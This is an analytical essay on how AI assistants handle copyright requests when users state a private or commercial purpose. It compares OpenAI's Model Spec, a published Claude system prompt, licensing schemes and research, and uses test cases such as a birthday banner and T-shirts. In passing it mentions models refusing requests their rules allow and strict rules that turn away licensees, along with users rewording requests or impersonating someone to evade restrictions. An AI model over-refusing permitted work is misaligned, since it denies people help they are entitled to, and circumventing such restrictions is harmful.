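The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority. Root-level rules come first, and no developer or user can override them. The next levels are rules that OpenAI can vary between products, then instructions from developers, then those from users, and finally defaults that context alone can override.

OpenAI's root-level rule on respecting creators is a single sentence, which requires the model to be as helpful as it can without disregarding creators, their work or their rights in it. OpenAI adds two examples. If a user asks for the lyrics of a copyrighted song, the model should decline to give them in full but offer to analyse the themes. If a user wants to read a news article without paying for it, the model should decline to bypass the paywall but ask what information the user needs.

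Neither user mentions a purpose. Both also ask for verbatim copying, so the examples offer little guidance on requests for a drawing of a known character or a chapter in a living author's style.

The rule's high rank doesn't have to exclude a clothing manufacturer with a merchandise licence, because a manufacturer with the owner's permission is respecting the owner's rights. But the model cannot confirm the licence, and the rule doesn't specify how far to believe someone who claims to have one.

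OpenAI also tells its models to operate within applicable law, which may depend on where the user is. In principle, this could make purpose relevant in some countries. Canada's exception for user-generated works, for example, covers only non-commercial uses. But a model would also have to apply the exception's other conditions. OpenAI gives no example in which local law makes purpose relevant.

### When the user's word counts

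The rule on creators is short, but other parts of the October 2025 version cover at length what users say about themselves, and give those statements different weight in different situations.

OpenAI allows a model to translate, summarise or edit restricted content that the user has supplied, and the model should assume that the user has the right to supply it. OpenAI lists its rule on creators under restricted content, so this exception appears to cover copyrighted text. A user could then get a German translation of a song by pasting in the lyrics, but not by giving only the title.

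OpenAI reasons that a user who already has the material gains little from having it transformed. That makes sense for a list of phone numbers, but less for a novel, because a translation is a derivative work that can sell in a country where few people read the original. Translating a novel to read at home does much less harm than publishing the translation, yet the model is supposed to make the same assumption about both users.

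OpenAI acknowledges that its model will often lack the context to judge a user's purpose, and it relies on other safeguards. Its terms forbid customers from violating other people's rights, and it may block particular requests, monitor accounts for unusual activity or respond to reports of unauthorised content.

In one of OpenAI's examples, an assistant should give the volume of a spherical bomb to a user who simply asks for it, but not to a user who says they need it to buy enough explosives, because helping would implicitly endorse the plan. The refusal depends on the user's admitted purpose and applies even though anyone can look up the formula for a sphere.

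When the user's intent is unclear, the model should usually assume the best and help. It should never ask about intent to decide whether to refuse, so a parent would not have to state a private purpose before getting a picture.

The T-shirt seller's remark would not meet this test for refusal, because a plan to sell shirts isn't illicit in itself. OpenAI takes a similar approach to commerce elsewhere, holding that a user who wants a business plan for a tobacco company should get one without first having to defend the ethics of the business. A seller who admitted planning to sell without a required licence would be much closer to the buyer of explosives, though the harm would be far smaller.

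OpenAI is more sceptical of a user's description of themselves when accepting it would get round a restriction. In one example, a 41-year-old father of two daughters asks the model to change his mind about a political candidate. OpenAI says the model should give him general arguments without tailoring them to him, because otherwise anyone could evade its ban on targeted persuasion by pretending to be the person they want to manipulate.

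The father may be telling the truth, but a campaign worker could type the same words, which is the problem of pooling. OpenAI also allows no "good cause" exception to its rules on restricted content, so a promise to use lyrics only at home doesn't help a user who asks for them in full.

OpenAI therefore believes users who admit to a bad purpose, but it does not always allow more when they claim a good one. Its rule on uploads places more trust in users, perhaps because they have already obtained the material elsewhere.

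### The October 2026 revision

OpenAI published a new version of its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. The company's announcement, *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, describes a document organised around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and harm minimisation. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values* that most rules remain defaults that users and developers can change.

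The rule on creators has probably changed little, if at all. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) gives a detailed account of the changes, covering context, oversight, side effects and style, but does not mention creators or copyright. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) compared the new version with an earlier one and found them similar in philosophy and practice. This evidence is indirect, since a summary could easily omit a one-sentence change.

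Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and so don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The older examples about lyrics and paywalls have the same weakness. They would be more instructive if they included a harder case, such as a parent who wants to use a cartoon character for a birthday.

OpenAI has also revised its guidance on what models should believe. An update in August 2026 clarified how they should handle false or unsupported premises, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*. The October version adds a section on context, which includes past conversations and stored memories. As summarised in KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), a model should:

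- keep what the user said separate from what the model has inferred;
- use a memory only when it is helpful, and not just because it is available;
- avoid treating a request made once as a lasting preference;
- state its assumption or ask when something is unclear, sensitive or costly to get wrong.

Suppose a user asked last week how to price T-shirts and today wants a picture of a dragon. Under this guidance, the model should not treat last week's question as a statement that the dragon is for sale. If the memory affects the answer, the user can ask how, and the model should explain fully and accurately. A seller could then learn that an old conversation had led to a warning about licences.

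KIberblick gives the example of an agent that pays a user's bills automatically but asks first if a supplier's bank details have changed. The question is useful because the user can check the new details with the supplier. If an assistant asks whether a picture is for sale, it can only get another statement it can't verify.

The new version also encourages models to point out consequences a user may have overlooked, while leaving the decision to the user. Mowshowitz quotes a passage about someone who might regret sending an angry email. A seller who has never heard of merchandise licences could similarly benefit from being told about them, and the model would not have to refuse the request.

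OpenAI concedes that its models do not yet fully follow the new document, as it also conceded about the old one. A model may therefore refuse a request that the rules allow, or produce a drawing that the rules forbid.

### Claude and the birthday banner

Anthropic's rules are much more specific. They are in Claude's system prompt, the text the model receives before the user's first message. Anthropic publishes the prompts for its consumer apps. The programmer Simon Willison compared the one for Fable 5.1 with its predecessor and found a long new section on copyright (*Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, 2026).

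Its first part deals with words and music. Claude should not copy out lyrics or poems, or quote from books or articles, even in part. The ban covers a chorus, the closing lines, a melody given as a list of notes, and a song that a user enters line by line and claims to have written. After one refusal, Claude should turn down smaller or rephrased requests for the same work for the rest of the conversation and offer a description or analysis instead.

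Songs and poems first published before 1929 are allowed, such as a Shakespeare sonnet or the Italian libretto of a Puccini aria. Claude should rely on its own knowledge of the publication date rather than the user's claim, and decline when unsure.

The second part covers pictures, including those Claude draws with code. Claude should not reproduce a particular artwork, album cover, poster, logo or product design. It should not draw a known character, mascot or brand figure, even in a new pose or setting.

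Claude should judge a request by what the finished picture would show. If the details clearly identify a known character, it should treat the request as if the user had named that character. If it declines the request, it also should not offer a thinly disguised version of the character.

Anthropic illustrates this with a request nearly identical to case A. A parent wants a birthday banner with a blue hedgehog running very fast, because their son "loves that little guy". Claude recognises Sonic, says in one sentence that it can't include him, and draws an axolotl on a skateboard instead. When Willison tried the same prompt, Claude refused in almost the same words and drew the axolotl, which he didn't think was very good.

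The parent wants the banner for one child, explains why the child would like it, and does nothing to suggest a sale. Claude refuses anyway, so the rule takes no account of purpose, and the T-shirt seller would get the same answer.

### Why Anthropic may have chosen a strict rule

Willison suggests two reasons. Anthropic added the section on lyrics within days of the news that Sony Music Publishing and Warner Chappell were suing it for training on databases of song lyrics, and he doubts this was a coincidence. He also notes that, unlike OpenAI and Google, Anthropic has no specialised image generator, and that Claude may only recently have become good enough at drawing with code for characters to be a problem.

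Both are guesses, but the first fits the design of the rule. If Anthropic is worried about its own liability, the user's purpose may not help it much, because a court that treats the provider as the copier would look at the provider's business. Studios have already sued other companies over generated characters. Refusing to print lyrics would not undo any copying during training, but it would give publishers fewer outputs to complain about.

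The rule also avoids several problems with relying on stated purpose. Sellers gain nothing by lying, so honest users are not at a disadvantage. Claude does not have to question the parent or decide whether a donation page is commercial. Persistent refusal makes it harder to get the picture by rewording the request, although it lasts only until the user starts a new conversation.

These advantages come at a high price for users with good reasons:

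- **Critics and teachers** may want to quote two lines of a modern poem in order to discuss them. Fair use often allows short quotations, but the prompt forbids reproducing even part of a poem.
- **Songwriters** may paste in their own lyrics one line at a time. If Claude mistakes them for a published song, saying "I wrote this" is not supposed to help.
- **Owners and licensees** may want a new drawing of a character that they have every right to use. Claude should still refuse.
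- **Parents** get an original character that their child has never seen. It may be charming, but it isn't Sonic.

The date for old works is also conservative. Works published in 1929 and 1930 had entered the public domain in the United States by January 2026, so under that date Claude should decline to reproduce some poems that anyone may freely copy.

The rule's downside depends on who makes these requests. In the earlier example of 1,000 users, refusing everyone stops all 300 sales but also denies 700 people a picture for private use. Anthropic may have good reason to think the legal risk outweighs the disappointment of those 700 people.

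The rule forbids copying passages and drawing characters, but the parts Willison quotes do not forbid imitating an author's style. The novelist in case C could therefore get her chapter and sell it. The fan-fiction writer in case E might also get a new story about known characters, though not an illustration of them. The advertiser in case D would have more trouble, because a recognisable parody may need to repeat some of the song's words.

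The published prompt is also only part of what Claude receives. When Willison asked about a feature that the prompt no longer mentioned, Claude replied that unpublished sections for particular tools, such as memory and web search, come after its core instructions. Anthropic does not publish the prompts for two of its other products, Claude Code and Claude Cowork, so businesses that use them may face different rules.

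The table compares how the two sets of rules treat what a user might say.

| What the user says | OpenAI's Model Spec, October 2025 | Prompt for Claude Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| "It's for my son's birthday" | The rule on creators does not mention private use | No effect: Claude still refuses to draw a known character |
| "I plan to sell it" | The rule on creators does not mention sales | No effect |
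| "Here is my text, please edit it" | Assume that the user has the right to provide it | No effect if Claude would be reproducing a protected song |
| "This poem is old enough to copy" | No specific instruction | Claude relies on its own knowledge of the date |
| "I know this is illegal" | Refuse | Not covered by the section on copyright |

### Paid plans as screening

Services that sell AI music and pictures often sort customers by something easier to check than their intentions, such as whether they pay. As of late 2025, for example, the song generator Suno allowed only non-commercial use of songs made on its free plan and gave paying subscribers the right to use theirs commercially. A free user and a subscriber could still type the same prompt and get a similar song.

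Charging for commercial rights is a form of screening. Suno doesn't know whether a user will release a song, but it knows whether the user has paid. Someone who wants a song for a family video has little reason to buy commercial rights, while someone who hopes to earn money from a song has more.

How well this works depends on what happens to people who don't pay. If a hypothetical plan costs $10 and a seller without one would lose $200 if their song were taken down, buying the plan makes financial sense once the seller thinks the chance of being caught is above 5%. A serious musician has more to lose, and so is more likely to subscribe than someone who hopes to make a few dollars. If nobody ever checks, the plan sorts sellers mainly by honesty, much as asking about their purpose would.

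Under Suno's terms, subscribing later did not give a user commercial rights to songs already made on the free plan, even if the user had no plans to sell them when making them. A hobbyist who made a song for fun and then received an offer for it would have needed to ask Suno for permission or make a new song.

Other companies have based their terms on a customer's revenue. In 2025, Midjourney required businesses with more than $1 million in annual revenue to buy one of its more expensive plans. Stability AI used the same threshold in the Community License it introduced in 2024 for its image models. Smaller businesses could use the models commercially for free, and larger ones needed a separate agreement.

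Both thresholds use a version of the actor definition of commercial purpose. A market trader who sells only AI-generated prints falls below the line, while a large firm that wants one picture for an internal slide is above it. This spares small sellers, unlike a rule against commercial requests. Revenue is easier to verify than intention because companies keep accounts, but unless a provider investigates its customers, it still depends on them to choose the right plan.

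None of these terms protects the person whose work the user imitates. The extra money goes to the platform, which can license only the rights it has. A T-shirt seller who buys the most expensive plan still has no permission from the owner of the cartoon character on the shirt. Sellers would be mistaken to read "commercial use included" as a promise that every picture is legal to sell.

### Tools sold as safe for business

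Adobe treats commercial users as the customers it most wants to help. It advertises its Firefly image generator as safe for commercial use, and says it trained the first models on licensed pictures from its own stock library, openly licensed works and material whose copyright had expired. It also offers some business customers an indemnity, a promise to cover certain legal claims over the output.

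An indemnity is more informative than an advertising slogan because a company that promises to pay for infringement claims will lose money if its generator often infringes. It therefore has a reason to control both the training data and the output. A seller who says "this is just for me" puts no money behind the claim, which makes it less believable.

Adobe's promise has limits. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly were AI-generated, including some from Midjourney, whose training data was much more controversial. The indemnity is also limited by its terms, and a customer who deliberately asks for somebody else's character should not expect Adobe to pay for any resulting claim.

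### When the provider gets the licence

A provider can also license characters from their owners, which removes much of the reason to ask users about their purpose. In December 2025 Disney and OpenAI announced a three-year agreement that would let people make short videos with more than 200 Disney, Marvel, Pixar and Star Wars characters in Sora, OpenAI's video generator. The agreement did not cover actors' faces or voices.

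In March 2026 OpenAI announced that it was shutting down Sora, and Disney dropped its planned investment. The deal ended more because of OpenAI's business priorities than because of how users had treated the characters, so its end is weak evidence of whether such licences can work.

The deal still shows how a licence differs from a user's promise. An owner can specify which characters are available, in what kind of product and for how long. The provider can build those limits into its software, and the owner can sue if it doesn't. A parent would not have to prove that a party was taking place. But permission to make a video in an app does not cover selling shirts, and the owner would still have to look for unlicensed goods.

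### Tests of how models behave

Published rules show what companies want their models to do. Researchers have tested what models do with protected works, but mostly by varying the request or the model rather than the user's purpose.

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them*, a 2024 study by He and colleagues, found that image and video generators could produce a character the user hadn't named. The words "videogame" and "plumber" could be enough to produce Nintendo's Mario. Removing a character's name from the prompt was therefore not a sufficient safeguard by itself. This supports Anthropic's decision to judge the finished picture rather than the words of the request, since a filter that looked only for "Sonic" would have missed the blue hedgehog.

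In *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't* (2025), Sharma and colleagues tried to make language models rely less on refusals. They worked with intellectual property experts to compile 18,000 examples covering nine kinds of infringement, then trained open models to prefer answers that were both lawful and useful, such as a summary in place of a copied passage. They called the result FUA-LLM, short for "fair use aligned".

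The researchers measured infringement and usefulness together, because a model could avoid infringement by refusing every request but would then be useless. In its best result, FUA-LLM reduced problematic outputs by 20% compared with other methods, though this figure depends on the researchers' judgement of what fair use allows.

The study suggests that a provider has better options than copying a work or flatly refusing. Its main result compares models, not users with different purposes, so it does not show whether a user who mentions money should get a different answer.

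Researchers could easily test the effect of stated purpose by sending an assistant the same request for a cartoon character hundreds of times and changing only the stated use: none, a birthday banner, T-shirts for sale, or T-shirts for sale under a licence. They would need many repetitions because an assistant may answer the same request differently each time. Willison's experiment covers only the banner, with a single attempt.

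If an assistant refused the seller more often than the parent, it would be applying a distinction that neither OpenAI's rule on creators nor Anthropic's prompt contains. It could have learned the distinction from its training data, where people often describe selling fan art as riskier than making it. If it refused licensed sellers as often as unlicensed ones, it would be reacting to the mention of money rather than the risk of infringement.

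## What commercial purpose could change short of refusal

When a user says they plan to sell the result, an assistant can take that into account without refusing. It can add advice, draw something less similar to the original, or ask about the use before it starts. The provider can also set limits that apply whatever the purpose, or reserve refusal for requests where the sale or advertising would itself be wrong. These responses differ in how much they burden an honest seller and how much a dishonest one gains by lying.

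### The same picture with advice

If the T-shirt seller in case B mentions the shop, the assistant could still draw the same character it would draw for the parent. It could then explain that shirts with this character usually need a merchandise licence, that crediting the creator doesn't replace permission, and that the owner could have the listing taken down or sue. It might also offer to draft a letter to the owner or design an original mascot that needs no licence.

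When a user says they plan to sell an image, an AI system could generate it and add a note about licensing. A seller who already has a licence would lose a few seconds reading the note. Hiding the plan to sell would gain a user almost nothing, since they would get the same image without the note.

Most sellers have a reason to be honest about their purpose, because the assistant can then make a more useful picture. If it knows that the picture is for a shirt, it can make the background transparent and choose colours that will print well on fabric. A seller who claims to want it for a child's wall gets a picture designed as a poster.

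Some sellers would still have a reason not to mention their commercial purpose, because anyone who has read a note about licences will find it harder to plead ignorance if the rights owner sues.

The provider may also be tempted to turn the note into an advertisement. It could recommend its own commercial plan whenever a user mentions a shop, though that plan gives the seller no rights in the character. OpenAI told its models in its October 2025 rules not to pursue revenue for the company. In one example, a user who is short of money asks about upgrading, and the model replies that the free plan may be enough.

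### Whether warnings change behaviour

People may ignore such notes or find them preachy, but notes don't have to be preachy. In OpenAI's tobacco example, the model skips the ethics but mentions the heavy regulation, which the founder needs to know about. Unlike a paragraph about respecting artists, a sentence about merchandise licences is useful in the same way.

It is harder to tell whether people act on the note. The closest evidence comes from Luo and Mortimer (2019), in *Infringing Use as a Path to Legal Consumption*. They worked with a stock-photo agency that had caught small businesses using its most expensive pictures without a licence. In late 2017 they sent 24,090 emails. Some linked only to the licence page for the picture in use, where a three-month licence typically cost $545 to $1,140. The rest also linked to the agency's budget site, where pictures started at $12.

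Of the firms that opened the first kind of email, 0.17% bought a licence within 14 days, compared with 2.63% of those that also learned about the budget site. Showing four similar pictures from that site raised purchases there from 2.0% to 2.9%, although the evidence for this smaller difference is weaker. Half of the buyers who saw the suggestions chose one of them.

A notice alone had almost no effect. Telling firms about a cheap lawful option had more, but about 97% of the firms that learned of it still bought nothing. Some may have taken the picture down, which would not appear in sales figures.

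The comparison with an assistant is also imperfect. The firms knew the agency had caught them and may have paid because they were worried, whereas an assistant gives its advice before anyone has printed a shirt. Nobody sells a $12 licence for a famous film character either, so the T-shirt seller's closest equivalent to the budget site is the offer of an original design.

Research on warnings about piracy gives mixed results. In *Psychological Reactance to Anti-Piracy Messages explained by Gender and Attitudes*, Whitman, Murad and Cox (2024) asked 962 adults how much film and television they intended to pirate, after showing some of them a message from a real anti-piracy campaign. A message about supporting creative work had no significant effect. One threatening message cut women's intentions by more than half but raised men's by 18%. The study measured stated intentions to pirate at home,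 so its results may not hold for actual behaviour or for people running a business.

Whitman and colleagues also review earlier studies that disagree about whether threats or appeals to fairness work better. One argues that anti-piracy campaigns backfire because they use too many arguments and make piracy seem normal. Another found that awareness of a French law that could cut off repeat infringers' internet connections raised iTunes sales in France by 22–25%, but an assistant can't back its advice with such a penalty.

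Strong wording may seem more effective than it is. According to the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, psychology instructor Joanne Ullman tested more than 70 symbols, words and phrases on 220 students, who rated "STOP" and "IMPORTANT" as more effective than "NOTICE". But the students were judging how effective a warning seemed, and Whitman and colleagues' results suggest that a threat can lead some people to do the opposite of what it asks.

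Whether advice is the better rule depends on how many sellers would act on it. In the earlier example of 1,000 requests, a private picture was worth +1 and an unlicensed sale −3. Suppose a share h of the 300 sellers get a licence or drop the plan, and helping each of them is also worth +1. Drawing the picture for everyone, with advice, is then worth 700 + 300h − 900(1 − h), or −200 + 1,200h. This is better than refusing everyone if h is above about 17%. If half the sellers hide their plan to sell, it is better than refusing only those who admit it when h is above 37.5%.

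A response like the one to the emails would fall far short of either figure. However, h also includes sellers who would have got a licence without advice. If they make up 40% of sellers, advice is the best of these rules even if the rest of the sellers ignore it.

### A version further from the source

An assistant could instead make its output less like the original when a user plans to sell it. *Nine Ways to Break Copyright Law and Why Our LLM Won't* (Sen Sharma, Sanyal and colleagues, 2025) presents FUA-LLM, a model trained to offer lawful alternatives, and a formula that can show how this works. The formula scores an answer as αH − βR, where H is how helpful the answer is and R is the risk that it infringes, both from 0 to 1. The weights α and β express how much the provider cares about helpfulness and risk.

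A provider could set a higher β for users who mention selling. In the table, α is 1 and the values of H and R are invented.

| Picture | H | R | Score if β = 0.5 | Score if β = 1 | Score if β = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The known character | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| A close lookalike | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| An original mascot | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

With a β of 0.5 for private users and 2 for sellers, the parent gets the character and the seller gets the mascot. A seller who lies raises the value of the picture from 0.4 to 1.0. Sellers therefore still have a reason to lie, but a weaker one than under a rule of refusal, where lying raises the value from 0 to 1.0.

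Substituting a mascot for the character most hurts a manufacturer with a merchandise licence, who has paid for the right to use the character. The assistant can avoid this by offering both. An unlicensed seller may well prefer the mascot, since nobody can order it off the market.

The lookalike is probably the worst choice for a seller. It may still infringe, so the seller could end up with a shirt that fewer people want and that needs a licence anyway.

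### A question about use before answering

An assistant might ask, "Is this for personal use or for sale?" Everyone then has to answer, including the parent, and an honest seller doesn't have to volunteer that information. Sellers will learn to say "personal" if "for sale" leads to a refusal, but they have little reason to lie if it leads to better advice.

OpenAI's 2025 rules include an example in which asking about a user's purpose is harmless. A user asks for a mayor's personal mobile number. The model declines, but offers to help the user reach the mayor through official channels if they explain why they want to get in touch. The user's reason affects what kind of help they get, but the model won't provide the number for any reason.

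The same rules advise against trivial clarifying questions and warn that too many confirmations could train users to approve everything automatically. A user who is asked whether every picture is for personal or commercial use will soon click "personal" without reading the question. That click is even less informative than a deliberate lie, because the user may not have thought about the use at all.

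It is better for the assistant to ask something it needs to know to do the work. An illustrator would naturally ask, "What size will you print it, and on what?", and a user who answers falsely gets the wrong file. The penalty is mild, though, since a seller who claims to want a banner can crop it to fit a shirt.

### A limit on closeness or scale

An AI system can limit how much its output takes from an existing work, whoever asks. FUA-LLM applies such a limit to song lyrics. In one example, a user wants the chorus of Adele's "Someone Like You" for a letter to a friend after a breakup. The model replies that the purpose may be personal and non-commercial, but still declines to reproduce the words. Copyright lawyers rated the model's answers about 8 out of 10 on average for being both lawful and helpful.

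Such a limit, like Anthropic's ban on drawing known characters, gives users no reason to lie about their purpose, but it also burdens licensed manufacturers and parents.

A provider could instead limit scale, for example by letting each account make 20 pictures of known characters a month. Parents would never notice the limit, but a shop that wanted 200 designs would reach it no matter what it said they were for. The provider could lift the limit for businesses that prove they have a licence.

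But the limit applies to the number of requests, and a seller can print a million shirts from one file. A determined seller can also open a second account, so the limit would mostly slow down people who want a large catalogue.

### Refusal where the sale is the wrong

Under the last response, an AI system refuses only in cases like *Midler*, where imitating a singer's voice to sell a product is part of what makes the imitation unlawful. An honest advertiser who has the singer's consent has to show it, and one who doesn't has to hire somebody else or use an anonymous voice.

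A firm can get the recording it wants by falsely claiming to be making a documentary. That lie is harder to believe when the firm wants the singer to praise its cars by name. When a request leaves the purpose open, the provider would do better, whatever the stated use, to ask for the singer's consent, because the singer can confirm having given it.

Advertisers sometimes have to disclose that an image is AI-generated even when nothing is wrong with the image itself. A New York law that took effect in June 2026 requires companies to disclose AI-generated people in advertisements. Amazon then told outside sellers to add particular keywords to the metadata of such images, according to *Amazon посилює боротьбу з використанням продавцями ШІ зображень* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian summary of CNBC's reporting. Characters from films, television and games are exempt.

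If the T-shirt seller asks for a realistic person wearing the shirt, an assistant that knows about the listing can add the keywords itself. A seller who claims the picture is for private use gets an unlabelled file and may break Amazon's rules.

### When the assistant carries out the sale

So far the assistant has only made a file. An agent, meaning an assistant that acts for the user on other websites and services, might also list the shirt for sale or place the advertisement. It then doesn't need to rely on what the user says about selling, because it enters the price and submits the listing itself.

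A listing for a shirt makes the commercial purpose clear but doesn't show whether the seller has permission, because listings for licensed and unlicensed shirts look much the same. A payment doesn't always indicate a commercial purpose. A parent's agent might pay a print shop for a party banner, for example, but that wouldn't make the party commercial.

The agent has better ways to find out. It can ask for the licence and check whether the name on it matches the shop's account. Forging a document takes more effort than typing "this is just for me", and leaves evidence. A seller could still take the picture elsewhere and list the shirt by hand, so this check mainly controls what the agent does.

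The check is justified because an assistant that publishes a listing offers the goods to the public on the seller's behalf. If it only draws the character, the seller may still abandon the plan or get a licence. Once it publishes the listing, the provider can no longer say that making a picture and selling it are separate acts, because its product has done both. Very little would change if the assistant prepared the whole listing and left the final click to the seller.

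PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026) calls legal liability for agents that harm consumers a wide-open question. Consumer Federation of America's *From AI Chatbots to Fake Sellers* argues that businesses should not escape responsibility for information just because AI generated it. That argument applies at least as well to a listing that an agent wrote and published.

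OpenAI's rules call for more caution with actions than with words. The 2025 version required an agent to stay within a scope agreed with the user, including how much it may spend and when it must stop for approval. Mowshowitz reports that under the October 2026 version, a model should not get around a restriction by delegating or acting indirectly. An agent that is not allowed to list unlicensed shirts therefore can't hand the job to another agent. The 2025 version also barred models from acting as enforcers of law or morality. Under that rule, an agent could decline to publish the listing, but it should not report the seller to the character's owner.

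Even an agent that sees the whole transaction may miss a problem with it. *AI Shopping Agents Bought A Fake Deal 37% Of The Time* (Manic, 2026) describes a test in which nine models did Christmas shopping 6,156 times. They bought an obviously fake deal in 37% of runs, although Claude Opus never did. *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (CBS News, 2026) reports that AI tools have steered shoppers to shops created by scammers. These agents were buying, but an agent that overlooks a fake deal may well overlook a missing licence.

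Marketplaces have started to write rules for AI-assisted selling. In October 2026, Etsy, the handmade-goods marketplace, banned listings generated by bots without human involvement and required at least one unaltered photo of the actual item, according to *AI is just the newest threat to Etsy's handmade promise* (Sataua, 2026). The rules cover nearly 6 million sellers (Rijo, 2026, *Etsy forces sellers to show one unaltered photo in every listing*). Etsy's new terms also restrict unauthorised AI use by third parties (Morton, 2026, *Etsy Expands AI Training Rights Over Seller Content*), so a selling agent may need Etsy's permission as well as the seller's.

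A photo can show that a shirt exists, but not that anyone licensed the character on it. Etsy's rule requiring real photos may not apply to the T-shirt seller, since Radar Digital's *Etsy requires real photos and updates rules for AI in listings* (2026) mentions exceptions for print-on-demand and customised items.

A seller's lack of permission can go unnoticed for a long time. Sataua describes a buyer who paid $4.38 for picnic-table plans and found that the photo belonged to a furniture company, which confirmed that it had never allowed the seller to use the image. The listing was still up about a year and a half later. Andrei Hagiu, who studies platforms at Boston University, told Sataua that it is costly to determine how someone made a product. He proposes separating permission to sell on Etsy from certification. A marketplace could likewise certify sellers who have shown their licences,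 and an agent could check for the certificate before publishing anything.

### The test cases under each response

The table shows what each user would get. The closeness column assumes a limit that rules out pictures of known characters and copied passages but allows new stories about those characters.

| Case | Same output with advice | Version further from the source | Question first | Limit on closeness | Refusal only where the sale is the wrong |
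|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Birthday banner | Picture | Picture | Picture, after a question | Original character | Picture |
| B. T-shirts | Picture and a note on merchandise licences | Original mascot | Picture and a note, if the seller is honest | Original character | Picture, but no help listing unlicensed shirts |
| C. Novel in a living author's style | Chapter | Chapter | Chapter, after a needless question | Chapter | Chapter |
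| D. Parody in an advertisement | Parody and a note on song rights | Parody that borrows less | Parody and a note: the purpose is already clear | Parody with few of the original words | Parody, but not in the singer's voice |
| E. Fan fiction with a donation page | Story and a note on donations | Story with new characters | Story, after a question that is hard to answer | Story | Story |

The assistant treats the parent making a banner and the seller making T-shirts most differently when it changes the picture only for sellers, which is also when the seller has the most to gain by posing as a parent. If it instead limits how closely any picture can resemble the original, neither of them gets the picture they wanted. The narrowest response is to give the seller the picture but decline to list the T-shirts for sale. An agent has good reason to decline that step because trademark law is mainly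 concerned with goods on sale.

The novelist gets her chapter in every case because she uses nothing that is legally protected. The main danger is that a careless note could make her think she needs a licence to write in a particular style.

A parody has to be recognisable, so if the assistant borrows less from the song to be safe, it may produce an advertising jingle that nobody connects with the original. Advice about the legal risk suits the firm better, since the firm can afford a lawyer and needs to know that US courts may be less lenient towards parody in advertising. Advice is not enough if the firm also wants the original singer's voice.

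New characters would defeat the point of the fan-fiction writer's story. She could truthfully answer yes or no if asked whether her use is commercial. The AI system could add a note warning her that linking to her donation page may disqualify her from Canada's non-commercial exception, and that removing the link would solve that problem.
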